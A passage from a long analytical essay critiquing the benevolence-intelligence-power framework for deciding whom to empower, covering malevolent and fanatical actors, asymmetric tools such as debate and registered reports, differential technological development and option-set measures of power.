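Here p is power, and q is how good the plan is for the long-term future, on a scale from −1 to 1. The plan's quality depends on both the actor's values and its judgement, so q corresponds to the combined axis in Aird and Shovelain's second graph.

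Suppose again that the sincere anti-nuclear campaigners have a mistaken plan, with q = −0.5 and p = 2, so V is −1. A grant that doubles their power makes V −2. Power is never negative here, so no grant can make a harmful plan helpful. If a good study persuades them to switch to a plan with q = 0.3, V rises to 0.6 without any grant, and doubling their power would then raise it to 1.2. A funder who likes the campaigners' values should therefore pay for the study first and consider the large grant afterwards.

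The study works because the campaigners want what the funder wants. Better judgement moves a plan towards the actor's values, which is harmful if the actor is a would-be dictator. Suppose his plan for a coup has a quality of only −0.2 because the coup would probably collapse in a week. An adviser helps him design one that would last, with a quality of −0.9. If his power is 2, V falls from −0.4 to −1.8. More intelligence therefore improves the future only if the actor's benevolence is above some threshold.

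The contrast between judgement and power is less sharp in practice. Part of a grant may pay for research that improves the plan, and a skill such as the campaigners' knowledge of court procedure may raise p without changing q. Someone offering training to an actor should ask whether it could plausibly change what the actor is trying to do, because training that couldn't is about as risky as money.

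### Is benevolence the safest thing to raise?

Aird and Shovelain conclude that raising an actor's benevolence is the most robustly good of the three changes, followed by raising its intelligence and then its power. They think more benevolence will very rarely make the future worse, even in an actor with little intelligence or power. But more benevolence would make the future worse in a fairly ordinary kind of case.

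Suppose a biology student who mostly wants a comfortable career is about to take a job developing shampoo. A friend persuades her that preventing human extinction matters more than anything else, so she turns down the job and, to warn people, publishes a list of every way she can think of to start a pandemic. Her values have improved enormously, but the world would have been safer if she had taken the job. Aird and Shovelain give broadcasting dangerous technologies as an example of what a less intelligent person might do while trying to reduce existential risk.

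In the second formula, her old plan had a quality of about zero and her new one has a negative quality. Becoming more altruistic moved her effort from something harmless to something that matters before she knew enough to do it well. Aird and Shovelain mention another way this could happen, though they don't present it as a problem. Becoming more benevolent and intelligent may increase an actor's prestige, which is a kind of power because it helps the actor influence others. If people admire the student for her sacrifice, more of them will read her list.

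An altruistic person who discovers that she is doing harm has a reason to stop, which a selfish person may lack. So the student is likely to improve over time, and if her mistakes are small and easy to reverse, making her more altruistic is probably still worthwhile. But some mistakes, like publishing the list, can't be undone, so it is much safer to make someone more benevolent if she will get advice before doing anything irreversible.

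Some historical atrocities seem to be much larger examples of harmful zeal. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It argues that many fanatics commit horrific acts out of sincere moral conviction, and that many are willing to die for their cause.

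These people aren't really counterexamples to Aird and Shovelain, because someone can sincerely believe in a cause without being benevolent. The essay argues that fanatics often value their enemies' suffering for its own sake, so an impartial altruist would rate them low on benevolence. The atrocity count also covers only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines, so it can't be used to measure how much harm well-meaning people have done with bad plans.

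The essay does show that someone trying to raise benevolence could easily raise zeal instead. A preacher who makes a congregation more devoted may or may not make its members care more about strangers. The essay's example of strong conviction without fanaticism is Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time. His conviction made him more effective, but he stayed open to evidence and correction, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence.

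Fanatics are also a problem for the claim that intelligence is safer to raise than power. That claim usually rests on the argument that a misguided actor may change course when it has better information, but the essay describes fanatics as essentially incorrigible, so information that contradicts their doctrine is unlikely to change their minds. The essay also says that leaders like Hitler, Mao and Stalin were remarkably good at gaining power, partly because they were skilled at propaganda and political manoeuvring. Their regimes allowed clear thinking in areas that served their strength and suppressed it elsewhere. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, but its nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis rejected "Jewish physics".

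A closed-minded actor uses new knowledge that helps it win and discards knowledge that threatens its doctrine and might have changed its aims. So the advantage of intelligence over power depends on the actor's willingness to revise its plans, and teaching a closed-minded actor may be no safer than giving it money.

### Safe to raise, but hard to raise

The ranking also assumes that the three changes are equally easy to bring about. A commenter, Marisa Jurczyk, suspected that benevolence might be the hardest to increase. Suppose an actor has a benevolence of 0.7 and a capability of 2, and a funder could afford to raise either its benevolence by 0.1 or its capability by 1. Under the first formula, raising benevolence would add 0.2 to V and raising capability would add 0.3, so raising capability would be the better use of the money.

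For an actor whose benevolence is 0.2, the same two choices would add 0.2 and subtract 0.2, respectively. A funder can therefore use the ranking to find the change least likely to backfire when the actor's values are in doubt, but not to find where the money would do the most good.

Aird replied to Jurczyk that the question was very important, and that people should use the BIP framework while also considering how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. He added that tractability should cover how hard it is to bring about *good* increases. It may be easy to make people in general more powerful but hard to do so only for those who would use the power well, so benevolence might be the more tractable target after all. He also expected big differences within each category. Teaching someone specific facts about existential risks is probably easier than improving their critical thinking.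 Many people already work on making others more empathetic and peace-loving, while far fewer work on making them care about beings in the distant future. He guessed that much of the empirical work needed to compare these options had not been done.

### Actors far below the threshold

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is about people whom almost nobody would want to make more capable. It defines a malevolent person as someone with clearly elevated levels of at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent mildly embarrassed, but very few enjoy watching torture or would kill old friends to consolidate power.

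Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that malevolent people often seek power and may be unusually common among business, military and political leaders. They also argue that malevolent people do better than others when politics is unstable, because someone reluctant to betray or murder is at a disadvantage. Such leaders could start wars, undermine institutions or set up a lasting regime.

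Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also note that extremist ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than anyone's personality. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, which suggests that the person in charge matters too. I find this comparison more persuasive than the list of dictators, although the Soviet Union had also changed by the time Khrushchev and Gorbachev led it.

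Althaus and Baumann's discussion of psychopathy fits the BIP rules well. A widely used checklist for psychopathy has twenty items in two groups. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both. Planning and self-control would be virtues in almost anyone else, but they make this person worse for the world, because someone with these traits may end up in government, while a more impulsive person is likely to end up in prison.

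They apply similar reasoning to technologies that might one day let parents select embryos for intelligence. They don't advocate using them, and they think that publicly promoting selection against malevolence would be premature. But if people start to create extraordinarily intelligent children, they think selecting against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies would be especially important, since extremely intelligent sadists would pose risks greater than any plausible benefit. Advanced AI could strengthen such people without changing anyone's genes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia", because an AI that does what its owner wants makes the owner more capable without changing the owner's values.

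Althaus and Baumann say that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate, rather than from malevolence. If so, improving people's judgement might do more good in total than improving their values, even though it is less safe in any particular case. In its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended", because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top priorities.

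### Telling who is benevolent

Aird and Shovelain suggest giving scholarships and training to people who show signs of impartial altruism, "e.g., in cover letters or prior activities". But cover letters are a poor way to detect malevolence. Althaus and Baumann point out that clever malevolent people can lie in interviews and questionnaires, and that the most dangerous have the motive and self-control to do it well. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries.

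The first formula shows how good a test would have to be. Suppose the funder who is 70 per cent sure that an applicant is benevolent uses an interview that every benevolent applicant passes, but so do half of the dangerous ones. Someone who passes is then benevolent with a probability of about 82 per cent, which is exactly the break-even point, so the interview has to catch more than half of the dangerous applicants before those who pass are worth funding. It may also miss the most harmful ones. *Reimagining malevolence*, another essay on these traits, says that current tests pick out the most visibly harmful people, who aren't necessarily the most harmful. If the impulsive applicants fail and the disciplined ones pass, the dangerous applicants who get through are worse than the average dangerous applicant.

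The starting figure of 30 per cent is deliberately high. *What is malevolence?*, a follow-up to Althaus and Baumann's work, reports that about 3 per cent of people who took dark-trait surveys on one website gave answers that would be concerning in someone with significant influence over transformative AI. People who choose to take such surveys may not be typical. With a 3 per cent chance of a benevolence of −1 and a 97 per cent chance of 0.7, the expected good from each unit of capability would be about 0.65, so a teacher doesn't need to screen a literacy class for malevolence. People competing to run a country are a different population, and the worst of them could do far more damage.

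Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop measures of malevolence that people can't easily manipulate. They discuss asking a candidate's former colleagues, whom the candidate may have charmed or bribed, and scanning brains for signs of pleasure at others' pain, which would need a lot of scientific progress. They also warn that governments might use such tests to label opponents as psychopaths. The BIP framework needs a test for benevolence too, but according to Skvarc et al. (2026), psychologists have studied benevolent traits much less than malevolent ones. The benevolent traits that Skvarc et al. list, such as faith in humanity, are about how someone regards people in general, and a person could score highly on them without giving much thought to people born centuries from now.

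An actor's sincerity is also weak evidence that making it more capable would be good. *What is malevolence?* argues that people with dark traits can have real moral convictions. Some narcissists, for example, sincerely believe they are exceptionally caring. According to the essay, some of its writers became interested in the subject after dealing with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. A community that rewards people for appearing altruistic should expect to have some members like this.

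### Judges with values of their own

Even knowing exactly what an actor values wouldn't settle whether those values are benevolent. Suppose one donor thinks animal suffering is the world's most important problem, and another thinks saving souls is. Both are honest, but each may place the other below the threshold for benevolence. If both follow the BIP rules, each will avoid strengthening the other and will spend money trying to convert the other's supporters, and much of that spending will cancel out. Aird and Shovelain acknowledge in a footnote that people disagree about whether moral advocacy is zero-sum in this way.

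Their main answer to moral disagreement is that some differences in benevolence are clear and important despite it. For example, both donors would rather see a typical person in charge of an army than a sadist. This is true, but a funder hardly needs a framework to make a choice that clear. The hard choices are between applicants who all seem decent and want somewhat different things.

More helpfully, they suggest in another footnote that taking moral uncertainty seriously might itself be part of benevolence. More benevolent actors would then work harder to find out what they should value and be more willing to engage in moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each side thinks worthwhile. The two donors could recognise some benevolence in each other without agreeing about animals or souls. This standard also gives a reason to be wary of fanatics, whatever their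 doctrine. But someone certain of a revealed truth won't accept that doubt is a virtue, so it isn't neutral either.

The judge's own interests make things worse. A funder who decides that people like herself are the most benevolent gets to strengthen her friends with a clear conscience. Althaus and Baumann observe that people are too eager to see political opponents as malevolent, and tend to overlook the misdeeds of their own side. They can also misjudge an ally they need. Churchill, after remarking that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, added, "But I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin". (Althaus and Baumann allow that some remarks like this may have been diplomacy.)

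Followers of a whole political tradition can make the same mistake. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that danger also comes from people who are confident that their worldview is rational and benevolent. The reader's example was the mass killing in Indonesia in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. Between 500,000 and a million people died. In BIP terms, governments that saw themselves as defending freedom made the killers more capable.

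A funder can guard against some of this by asking people who disagree with her to rate the same applicants, and by making grants small enough to stop if she turns out to be wrong. In reply to Shulman, Aird accepted that looking at the nature of the change may often be more useful than looking at the actors who would receive it. That would at least spare the funder from judging everyone's character.

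## Can a change favour good aims whoever receives it?

A funder could worry less about an applicant's character if the gift would help a good plan a lot and a bad one very little. Carl Shulman, commenting on Aird and Shovelain's post, argued that people who want to do good should look for gifts like this. He noted that resources can help competent people more than incompetent ones, and some goals more than others.

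Shulman's first example was reproducible science. If scientists have to show that others can repeat their results, those who study real effects will tend to gain prestige, but the same norms limit what they can do with it. A chemist who became famous this way would find it hard to promote a useless drug with p-hacked studies, in which a researcher tries different analyses of the data until one looks significant. His second example was democracy, which gives power to people who can win elections but requires them to keep the voters' approval. His third was GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It may gain a lot of influence over donors who want to do as much good as possible, but it couldn't persuade most of them to fund a charity that had failed in large randomised trials.

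*Asymmetric institution*, a personal wiki page that collects such examples, distinguishes between how these institutions give influence to people with certain qualities and how they restrict what those people can use it for. Betting does the first much better than the second. People who forecast well win money, but they can spend it on anything. They can also use their track record to convince others of something false, at least until they lose enough bets.

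The restrictions matter because a funder judges an applicant's character once, before the money goes out, and people may change afterwards. If GiveWell's managers were replaced by people who wanted to help their friends' charities, donors would still expect evidence from trials, and the new managers would lose influence if they couldn't provide it.

Democracy seems to be the weakest of the three examples, because the need for voters' approval restrains politicians who want to rob voters much more than it restrains those who want to rob foreigners or people who haven't been born yet.

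Shulman concluded that altruists should give special weight to "asymmetric tools favoring correct views, like science, debate, and betting". He thought flexible power, which serves many goals about equally well, was of more interest to selfish people and to people whose aims such tools favour less. This makes sense, because someone whose plan would do well in a randomised trial loses little by promising to run one.

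Stefan Schubert restated the idea in a reply, saying that we can create structures, norms and practices that help *anyone* do good effectively, instead of or in addition to giving flexible power to people who seem benevolent and intelligent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends both empowering responsible actors and using AI to improve humanity's decision-making, as separate measures.

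Aird agreed with Shulman but said the framework already "technically" captured Shulman's point. A tool that is more useful for good plans gives more power to benevolent actors under the framework's definition of power. Aird accepted that the post had neither emphasised this nor made it explicit, so he added footnotes 11 and 13.

Aird is right about the definitions, but they don't prompt anyone to look for tools that favour good aims whoever receives them. The framework's nine rules all start from a recipient and concern whether it is benevolent enough to strengthen. Someone who followed them carefully might spend years getting better at choosing whom to fund without ever considering a gift that would be safe to give to everyone.

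### What the funder no longer has to know

In the earlier invented example, money raised both the health agency's and the would-be dictator's chance of success by 10 percentage points. Knowledge of which health charities work raised the agency's chance by 15 points and did not change the dictator's.

Suppose a funder has an applicant who is either the agency or the dictator, and can't be sure which. Suppose also that a successful coup would do ten times as much harm as halving malaria deaths would do good. If p is the probability that the applicant is the agency, the expected value of each gift, measured in points of the agency's success, is:

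Money: 10p − 10 × 10(1 − p)

Knowledge: 15p

The money does more good than harm only if p is above about 91 per cent. The knowledge does good at any p above zero, so the funder could publish it without holding the interview.

This depends on the dictator gaining nothing from the knowledge. If he used the list of charities to choose his targets and gained 2 points, the knowledge would be worth 15p − 20(1 − p). The funder would then have to be at least 57 per cent sure that the applicant was the agency. That is still well below 91 per cent, but publishing the list would no longer be obviously safe.

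So a funder who assesses the gift needs to know less about the applicant but more about how people could use the gift, which is sometimes easier to find out. A dictator can lie about his intentions in an interview, but he can't change whether a list of charities is useful for a coup. The funder can still be biased if she assumes that any tool that helps people like herself must favour good aims.

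### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, introduced the terms in 2017 in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was responding to writers who had given up on using facts and logic to persuade supporters of Brexit or Donald Trump, and recommended compelling stories and emotional appeals instead.

A symmetric weapon works equally well for good and bad people. Alexander's main example was violence, since a bad person's punches are just as hard as a good person's. He thought rhetoric was symmetric too, because Martin Luther King and Hitler were both very good at it. A health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker who got lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company funded. If both hire good film-makers, viewers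 may find the films equally convincing.

An asymmetric weapon works better for the good side. Alexander's example was logical debate, because under ideal conditions the side that is right can present stronger evidence. He admitted that debate is slow, annoying and hard to do on a large scale, and that it works only on people willing to listen. But he thought that a side using only symmetric weapons would win only by luck, about half the time.

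A small advantage can matter a great deal over many contests. If the side that is right has a 52 per cent chance of winning each of 1,001 independent arguments, it has about a 90 per cent chance of winning most of them. Real arguments aren't independent, since people repeat what they heard in the last one, so the real chance would be lower.

Alexander also explained why the side that is wrong might agree to use such a weapon. He imagined a psychiatrist called Sally whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. The patient is a powerful politician, so she can't force him to take medication. She proposes that they both take it, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure *her*. In the same way, two sides that are each sure of being right may both agree to a fair test. This is an important advantage over giving power directly to the good side, which the other side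 would try to prevent.

Whether debate favours the truth is partly an empirical question. Alexander discussed a study in which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting people's misconceptions sometimes strengthened them. Porter and Wood tried to replicate this and found the opposite. The four then designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and found that corrections generally didn't backfire.

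This is encouraging for fact-checkers, but it doesn't show that debate is asymmetric. An equally skilful falsehood might move people as far from the truth as a correction moves them towards it. To find out, researchers would have to give one group the best case for a true claim and another the best case for a false one, then compare how far each group moved.

Alexander's own experience suggests that arguments can sway people in either direction. When he published a case against voting for Trump, several Trump supporters told him it was the best they had seen or had shifted some of their views, though most of those he quoted still planned to vote for Trump. Other readers then posted arguments for Trump, and two people who had been leaning towards Hillary Clinton said they were uncomfortably close to being convinced. These are a few comments from unusually argumentative readers, so we can't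 judge from them which effect is stronger.

### Weapons that favour the wrong side

A 52 per cent advantage for the wrong side would have just as strong an effect over 1,001 arguments. LessWrong's short entry *Asymmetric Weapons* credits Davis Kingsley, who wrote the post *Asymmetric Weapons Aren't Always on Your Side*, with the warning that a strategy can favour the bad side too.

Many methods favour some people for reasons unrelated to being right. Shouting favours loud people, and television advertising favours rich people. A planning consultation with nine evening meetings favours residents with free evenings. A rule that participants must stay calm favours those with less at stake, since people may find it easier to discuss a demolition calmly when the house isn't theirs. People tend to support whichever procedures they do well under, often without noticing.

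Violence may not be symmetric either. Alexander thought it gave ruthless people an advantage, and Kingsley thought fascists were better at it than their opponents. But a country needs factories, engineers and many cooperative people to win a long war, and decently run countries may be better at producing these. Alexander would probably reply that the good side gets its larger army by first persuading people that it is good. Violence may favour different sides in a street fight and a world war, so anyone who wants to know which side a method favours has to look at how people use it.

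Alexander criticised his own favourite example two years later, in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). He still thought that unlimited intelligence, evidence and time would lead people to the truth. But he pointed out that they might move further from it for a while first.

His views on the minimum wage had gone back and forth like this. At fifteen he thought it obviously helped poor people, because it gave them money. At twenty he had learned basic economics and thought it obviously hurt them, because it destroyed jobs. At twenty-five he had read a couple of studies that found no job losses, so he was in favour again. By thirty he knew that a meta-analysis of 64 studies had found no harm and a review of more than 100 had found a lot, and he was hopelessly confused.

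Alexander suggested that this can happen whenever most of the easy arguments favour one answer and most of the difficult arguments favour the other. He called some of these questions epistemic traps, because studying them more makes people more wrong, up to a point that perhaps nobody has reached yet.

Debate can also favour whichever side is easier to explain. Alexander thinks the United States should pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries a million dollars a year. He estimates that this would cost each person about two dollars and pay for itself many times over if it attracted people who made even slightly better decisions. But he expected to lose badly if he argued for it on Twitter, where someone could ask why he wanted to give money to millionaires while single mothers were going hungry. In a poll he cited, only 9 per cent of Americans wanted to pay members of Congress more.

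The same thing can happen in private. Autistic people often make repetitive movements, known as stimming, and many can't explain why. Alexander said a psychiatrist can easily get a patient to admit that stimming does more harm than good, but the patient then goes on stimming far away from the psychiatrist. Some neurological theories explain how stimming helps, but few patients know them, so the psychiatrist wins the argument despite being wrong.

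Alexander's largest example is less convincing. Around 1900, many of Britain's best-informed intellectuals were socialists, while many less educated people opposed socialism out of loyalty to king, country and God. Alexander thinks the second group was right, and that good economic arguments for its position appeared only about 25 years later. But Edward Pease, the socialist he quotes, also wanted to protect people against sickness and old age, which many people who reject communism would now support. The intellectuals may have been wrong about central planning and right about pensions, in which case thinking harder had taken them closer to the truth on one question and further from it on another.

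Alexander didn't give up on reasoning. He recommended finding out why a tradition exists before abandoning it, trying changes on a small scale first, and leaving unpopular ideas alone for a while to see if they improve. For some time, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun explained the evidence less well than its rival did, and it might have disappeared if astronomers had been less tolerant.

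These examples show that a funder should care what kind of debate it supports, not that debate is a bad thing to fund. Alexander had already said in his first essay that a productive debate needs two people who want to be there, respect each other, stick to the subject and have no audience cheering them on. A grant that paid two economists who disagreed about the minimum wage to design a study together seems much more promising than a grant for more hostile televised debates, which could easily make people more wrong about congressional pay.

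### Do stricter rules make science more truthful?

Shulman's claim about science is easier to test than Alexander's claim about debate, because some journals have changed their rules. Journals normally decide whether to publish a study after seeing the results, and they are more likely to accept it if the results support the hypothesis. This gives researchers a reason to p-hack, or to invent a hypothesis after seeing the data and present it as a prediction.

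A registered report removes much of this incentive. The journal reviews the question and the method before the researchers collect data, and decides whether to publish on that basis. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports that more than 300 journals offered this option by late 2021. A careless or dishonest scientist can also submit a registered report, but will find it harder to produce a false result that way.

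The psychologist Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis tested in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

It's hard to believe that psychologists guess right 96 per cent of the time, especially since many of their studies are too small to detect the effects they are looking for. But the new rules might not explain the whole difference. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Also, Scheel's team found the ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", so those papers weren't matched to the registered reports by topic.

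*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) partly addressed this problem by matching each of 170 registered reports to two similar ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses. O'Mahony still warned that more research was needed to show that the format caused the difference, since matching papers by topic can't reveal what the researchers privately expected to find.

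Parapsychology provides an unusually good test because most scientists think they already know the answer. *Registered reports* examined 60 papers on subjects such as extrasensory perception. Of the 232 hypotheses tested in ordinary papers, 28.4 per cent had statistically significant results, compared with 8.4 per cent of the 131 in registered reports. If extrasensory perception does not exist, about 5 per cent of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The margin of error for registered reports (4.0 to 16.8 per cent) includes that figure, whereas the rate for ordinary papers is more than five times what chance would produce. For readers who don't believe in extrasensory perception, this is evidence that the stricter rules brought the results closer to the truth, rather than just producing more null results.

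Less demanding rules may achieve much less. Researchers can preregister a study by posting their hypotheses and planned analyses online beforehand, without any journal agreeing to publish the results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, leaving out registered reports. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found no good evidence of any of this. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, and their researchers had more often calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

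Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, found fewer positive results in preregistered work. Both included registered reports.

| Comparison | What had the stricter rules | Positive results with the stricter rules | Positive results without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports in psychology | 44% | 96% |
| *Registered reports* | Registered reports in parapsychology | 8.4% | 28.4% |
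| Toth and colleagues | Preregistered studies, including registered reports | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Preregistered papers, including registered reports | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistered studies only | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The rows don't all use the same measure, so they can't be ranked by the size of the gap. But together they suggest that the promise to publish whatever the result may be more important than the public plan. A researcher who has only posted a plan still has to get the finished paper past an editor who may prefer positive results. If this is right, someone designing an asymmetric tool should focus first on what people gain from being wrong, and less on getting them to write down their intentions.

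Stricter rules, such as those for registered reports, don't seem to make research less original. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity.

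But a tool can't favour the truth if the people who most need it don't use it. Of 2,006 sports-science articles examined in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, only 10 per cent were preregistered. The share was 13.8 per cent in the highest-ranked quarter of journals and 2.8 per cent in the lowest. Positive results also still bring prestige outside these formats. O'Mahony found that papers with more positive findings got more citations, whether or not they were registered reports. And prestige that a scientist earns honestly can carry over to subjects where the rules don't apply, as when people listen to a physicist's bad advice about diets because he is good at physics.

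### True beliefs in bad hands

Even a method that reliably favours the truth may not favour good aims. Shulman wrote of tools that favour "truth, or better solutions", and Alexander described the good guys as the people who are right. True beliefs and good aims often go together, but a well-run research programme on how viruses spread between people would produce true beliefs that a terrorist could use.

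Dan, a commenter from the Center for Applied Rationality (an organisation that taught reasoning skills), used Alexander's distinction to explain what rationality training is for. He said a productivity trick helps people get more done, while a rationality technique helps them get more done where that is a good idea. For the sincere anti-nuclear campaigners, a productivity trick would work like the grant, and a rationality technique would work like the honest study of their plan.

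The dictator could learn a rationality technique too, and it would steer him away from plans that were bad *for him*. Like intelligence in Aird and Shovelain's sense, the technique helps users choose good plans over bad ones for achieving whatever they want, but it favours neither the dictator's values nor the campaigners'.

A method that favours the truth tends to favour good aims when bad plans depend on other people's mistakes. For example, good research on smoking threatens a tobacco company that wants customers to think smoking is safe. The method also favours good aims when the people with bad plans mean well, as the campaigners do. But a terrorist who wants to build a weapon doesn't need anyone to be mistaken, and knowing more helps him build a better one.

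Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into other causes of disease to draw attention away from smoking. Registered reports would not have prevented this, because the companies misled people through their choice of questions, and rules about methods don't restrict that choice.

Alexander does think that the good side has "more compelling moral principles" as well as better evidence, so that debate should improve people's values along with their factual beliefs. He may be right. Someone who believes that foreigners feel less pain than his countrymen is making a factual mistake, and losing an argument about it might make him kinder. But someone who knows exactly how much foreigners suffer and doesn't care hasn't made a mistake that evidence could correct. Debate could improve his values only if there are moral arguments that move people towards better values more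 reliably than towards worse ones. Comparing registered reports with ordinary papers can't show whether there are.

So a funder who can't judge recipients' values, but has found a tool that favours the truth, still needs to ask whether the worst people who might use it are held back mainly by false beliefs. If so, a tool that corrects those beliefs is as dangerous as money.

### Where the tool goes next

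A gift often reaches people the funder never considered. Another commenter, Halffull, tried applying Aird and Shovelain's framework to some projects of their own and felt that half of it was missing. Halffull suggested three further questions:

1. How easy is the tool to use for a benevolent purpose compared with a malevolent one?
2. How likely is the idea to spread from a benevolent actor to a malevolent one?
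3. How likely is the group that receives it to keep it contained?

The answer to the first question determines how much the other two matter. If a tool is useful only for good purposes, like a simple treatment for dehydration, it's best if it spreads quickly and the group keeps talking about it. If it's equally useful for harm, its spread is the main danger. The list of ways to start a pandemic that the biology student published did badly on all three questions, because it was more useful to attackers than to most defenders, easy to copy and available to anyone.

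Aird replied that the framework could capture all three questions. A tool that is easier to use for good increases the power of benevolent actors more than that of malevolent ones. An idea that spreads easily is harder to direct only to benevolent actors, so it's more likely to strengthen malevolent ones. If spreading the idea would be harmful, an actor who is likely to spread it either doesn't care enough about the consequences or doesn't foresee them, and is therefore less benevolent or less intelligent.

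The last part of this reply overlooks accidents. Suppose twenty careful and well-meaning researchers share a dangerous method, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing it through a stolen laptop or a misdirected email. If these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 33 per cent. With five researchers it would be about 10 per cent. The larger group is more likely to leak the method even though its members are just as benevolent and intelligent, so a funder needs to consider the group's size and computer security as well as its members' character.

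Aird did add that for projects that work mainly by spreading ideas, he might rely more on other concepts than on the framework. These included information hazards (risks from spreading true information) and what Convergence had called memetic downside risks (risks from the unintended effects of ideas as they spread and change).

### Which technology comes first

For some technologies, containment can only delay the spread. In such cases, Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002, people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. He called this differential technological development.

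Suppose that in ten years anyone with a modest laboratory will be able to make a dangerous virus. If a way of producing vaccines very quickly arrives in eight years, the world will be ready. If it arrives in fifteen, attackers will have five years in which they can make viruses and nobody can respond in time. The technologies and the values of everyone involved are the same in both cases. Bringing the vaccine technology forward by seven years could therefore save many lives without anyone having to identify the attackers.

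Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) distinguished several kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from another technology. Some make the risky technology safer, as better containment does for a laboratory. Some defend society against its effects, as vaccines do. Others replace it by doing the same job less dangerously. A funder who can't persuade anyone to stop using a risky technology may still be able to pay for a substitute they would prefer.

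A vaccine platform isn't an obvious fit for the BIP framework, but Aird and Shovelain suggested in a footnote that we could describe it as lowering the intelligence and power people need to prevent biological disasters, and raising what they need to cause them. In effect, it would strengthen benevolent actors and weaken malevolent ones without acting on any of them directly.

Developing a vaccine platform is probably the clearest case of a change that favours good aims whoever receives it, because even a terrorist who got hold of the platform could use it for little except making vaccines. But some vaccine work could still help attackers. A programme that created new viruses to prepare vaccines against them would give attackers viruses to steal before the vaccines were ready. And a reliable vaccine could make a biological attack more attractive to a government that planned to vaccinate its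 own soldiers first, so a funder would also want to know who could get the vaccine, and how soon.

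## Can power be measured without saying what the actor wants?

We can't measure Shulman's flexible power from any one actor's plan. To say that money is more flexible than a vaccine platform, we have to compare what each could do for goals its owner may not have. The colonel with no troops and no plan for a coup raised the same problem. An aim-neutral measure would depend only on what the actor could do.

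Ranking by set inclusion compares options without specifying what the actor wants, and it is hard to dispute. If one set of options contains another, the best option in the larger set is at least as good as the best in the smaller one, by any standard. For example, suppose Ana can travel by train, bus or bicycle, and Ben only by train or bus. Whatever the purpose of the journey, Ana can do at least as well as Ben, because she has all of his options.

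The comparison is safe for a lone chooser, who can ignore an extra option without losing anything. It can fail when other people react to it. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, discusses a three-member committee whose chair has an extra, tie-breaking vote. If everyone votes strategically, the chair can end up with worse outcomes than he would without that vote.

Even when only one person is choosing, set inclusion leaves most pairs of option sets unranked. If Ben swaps his bus for a car, neither his old set of options nor his new one contains the other. Set inclusion doesn't even rank a set of a thousand options above a single option that isn't in it. Ten options make 1,023 non-empty sets, and set inclusion ranks only about 11 per cent of the pairs. With twenty options, it ranks fewer than 1 per cent.

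### Counting the options

The simplest way to rank every pair is to count. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible assumptions about freedom of choice force us to do this:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
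3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

By the first assumption, a menu with only the train offers the same freedom as a menu with only the car. By the third, the two menus remain equal when the bus is added to both. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that all two-option menus are equal, and the second assumption ranks them above all one-option menus. The same reasoning extends to longer menus, so only the number of options matters, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves called naive.

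Amartya Sen objected that options differ in worth. A prisoner who may choose among three miserable cells has as many options as a graduate with three good job offers, but it would be odd to call them equally free. But Braham also quotes a 1984 essay in which Sen says that freedom concerns what a person can do, not just the utility that results.

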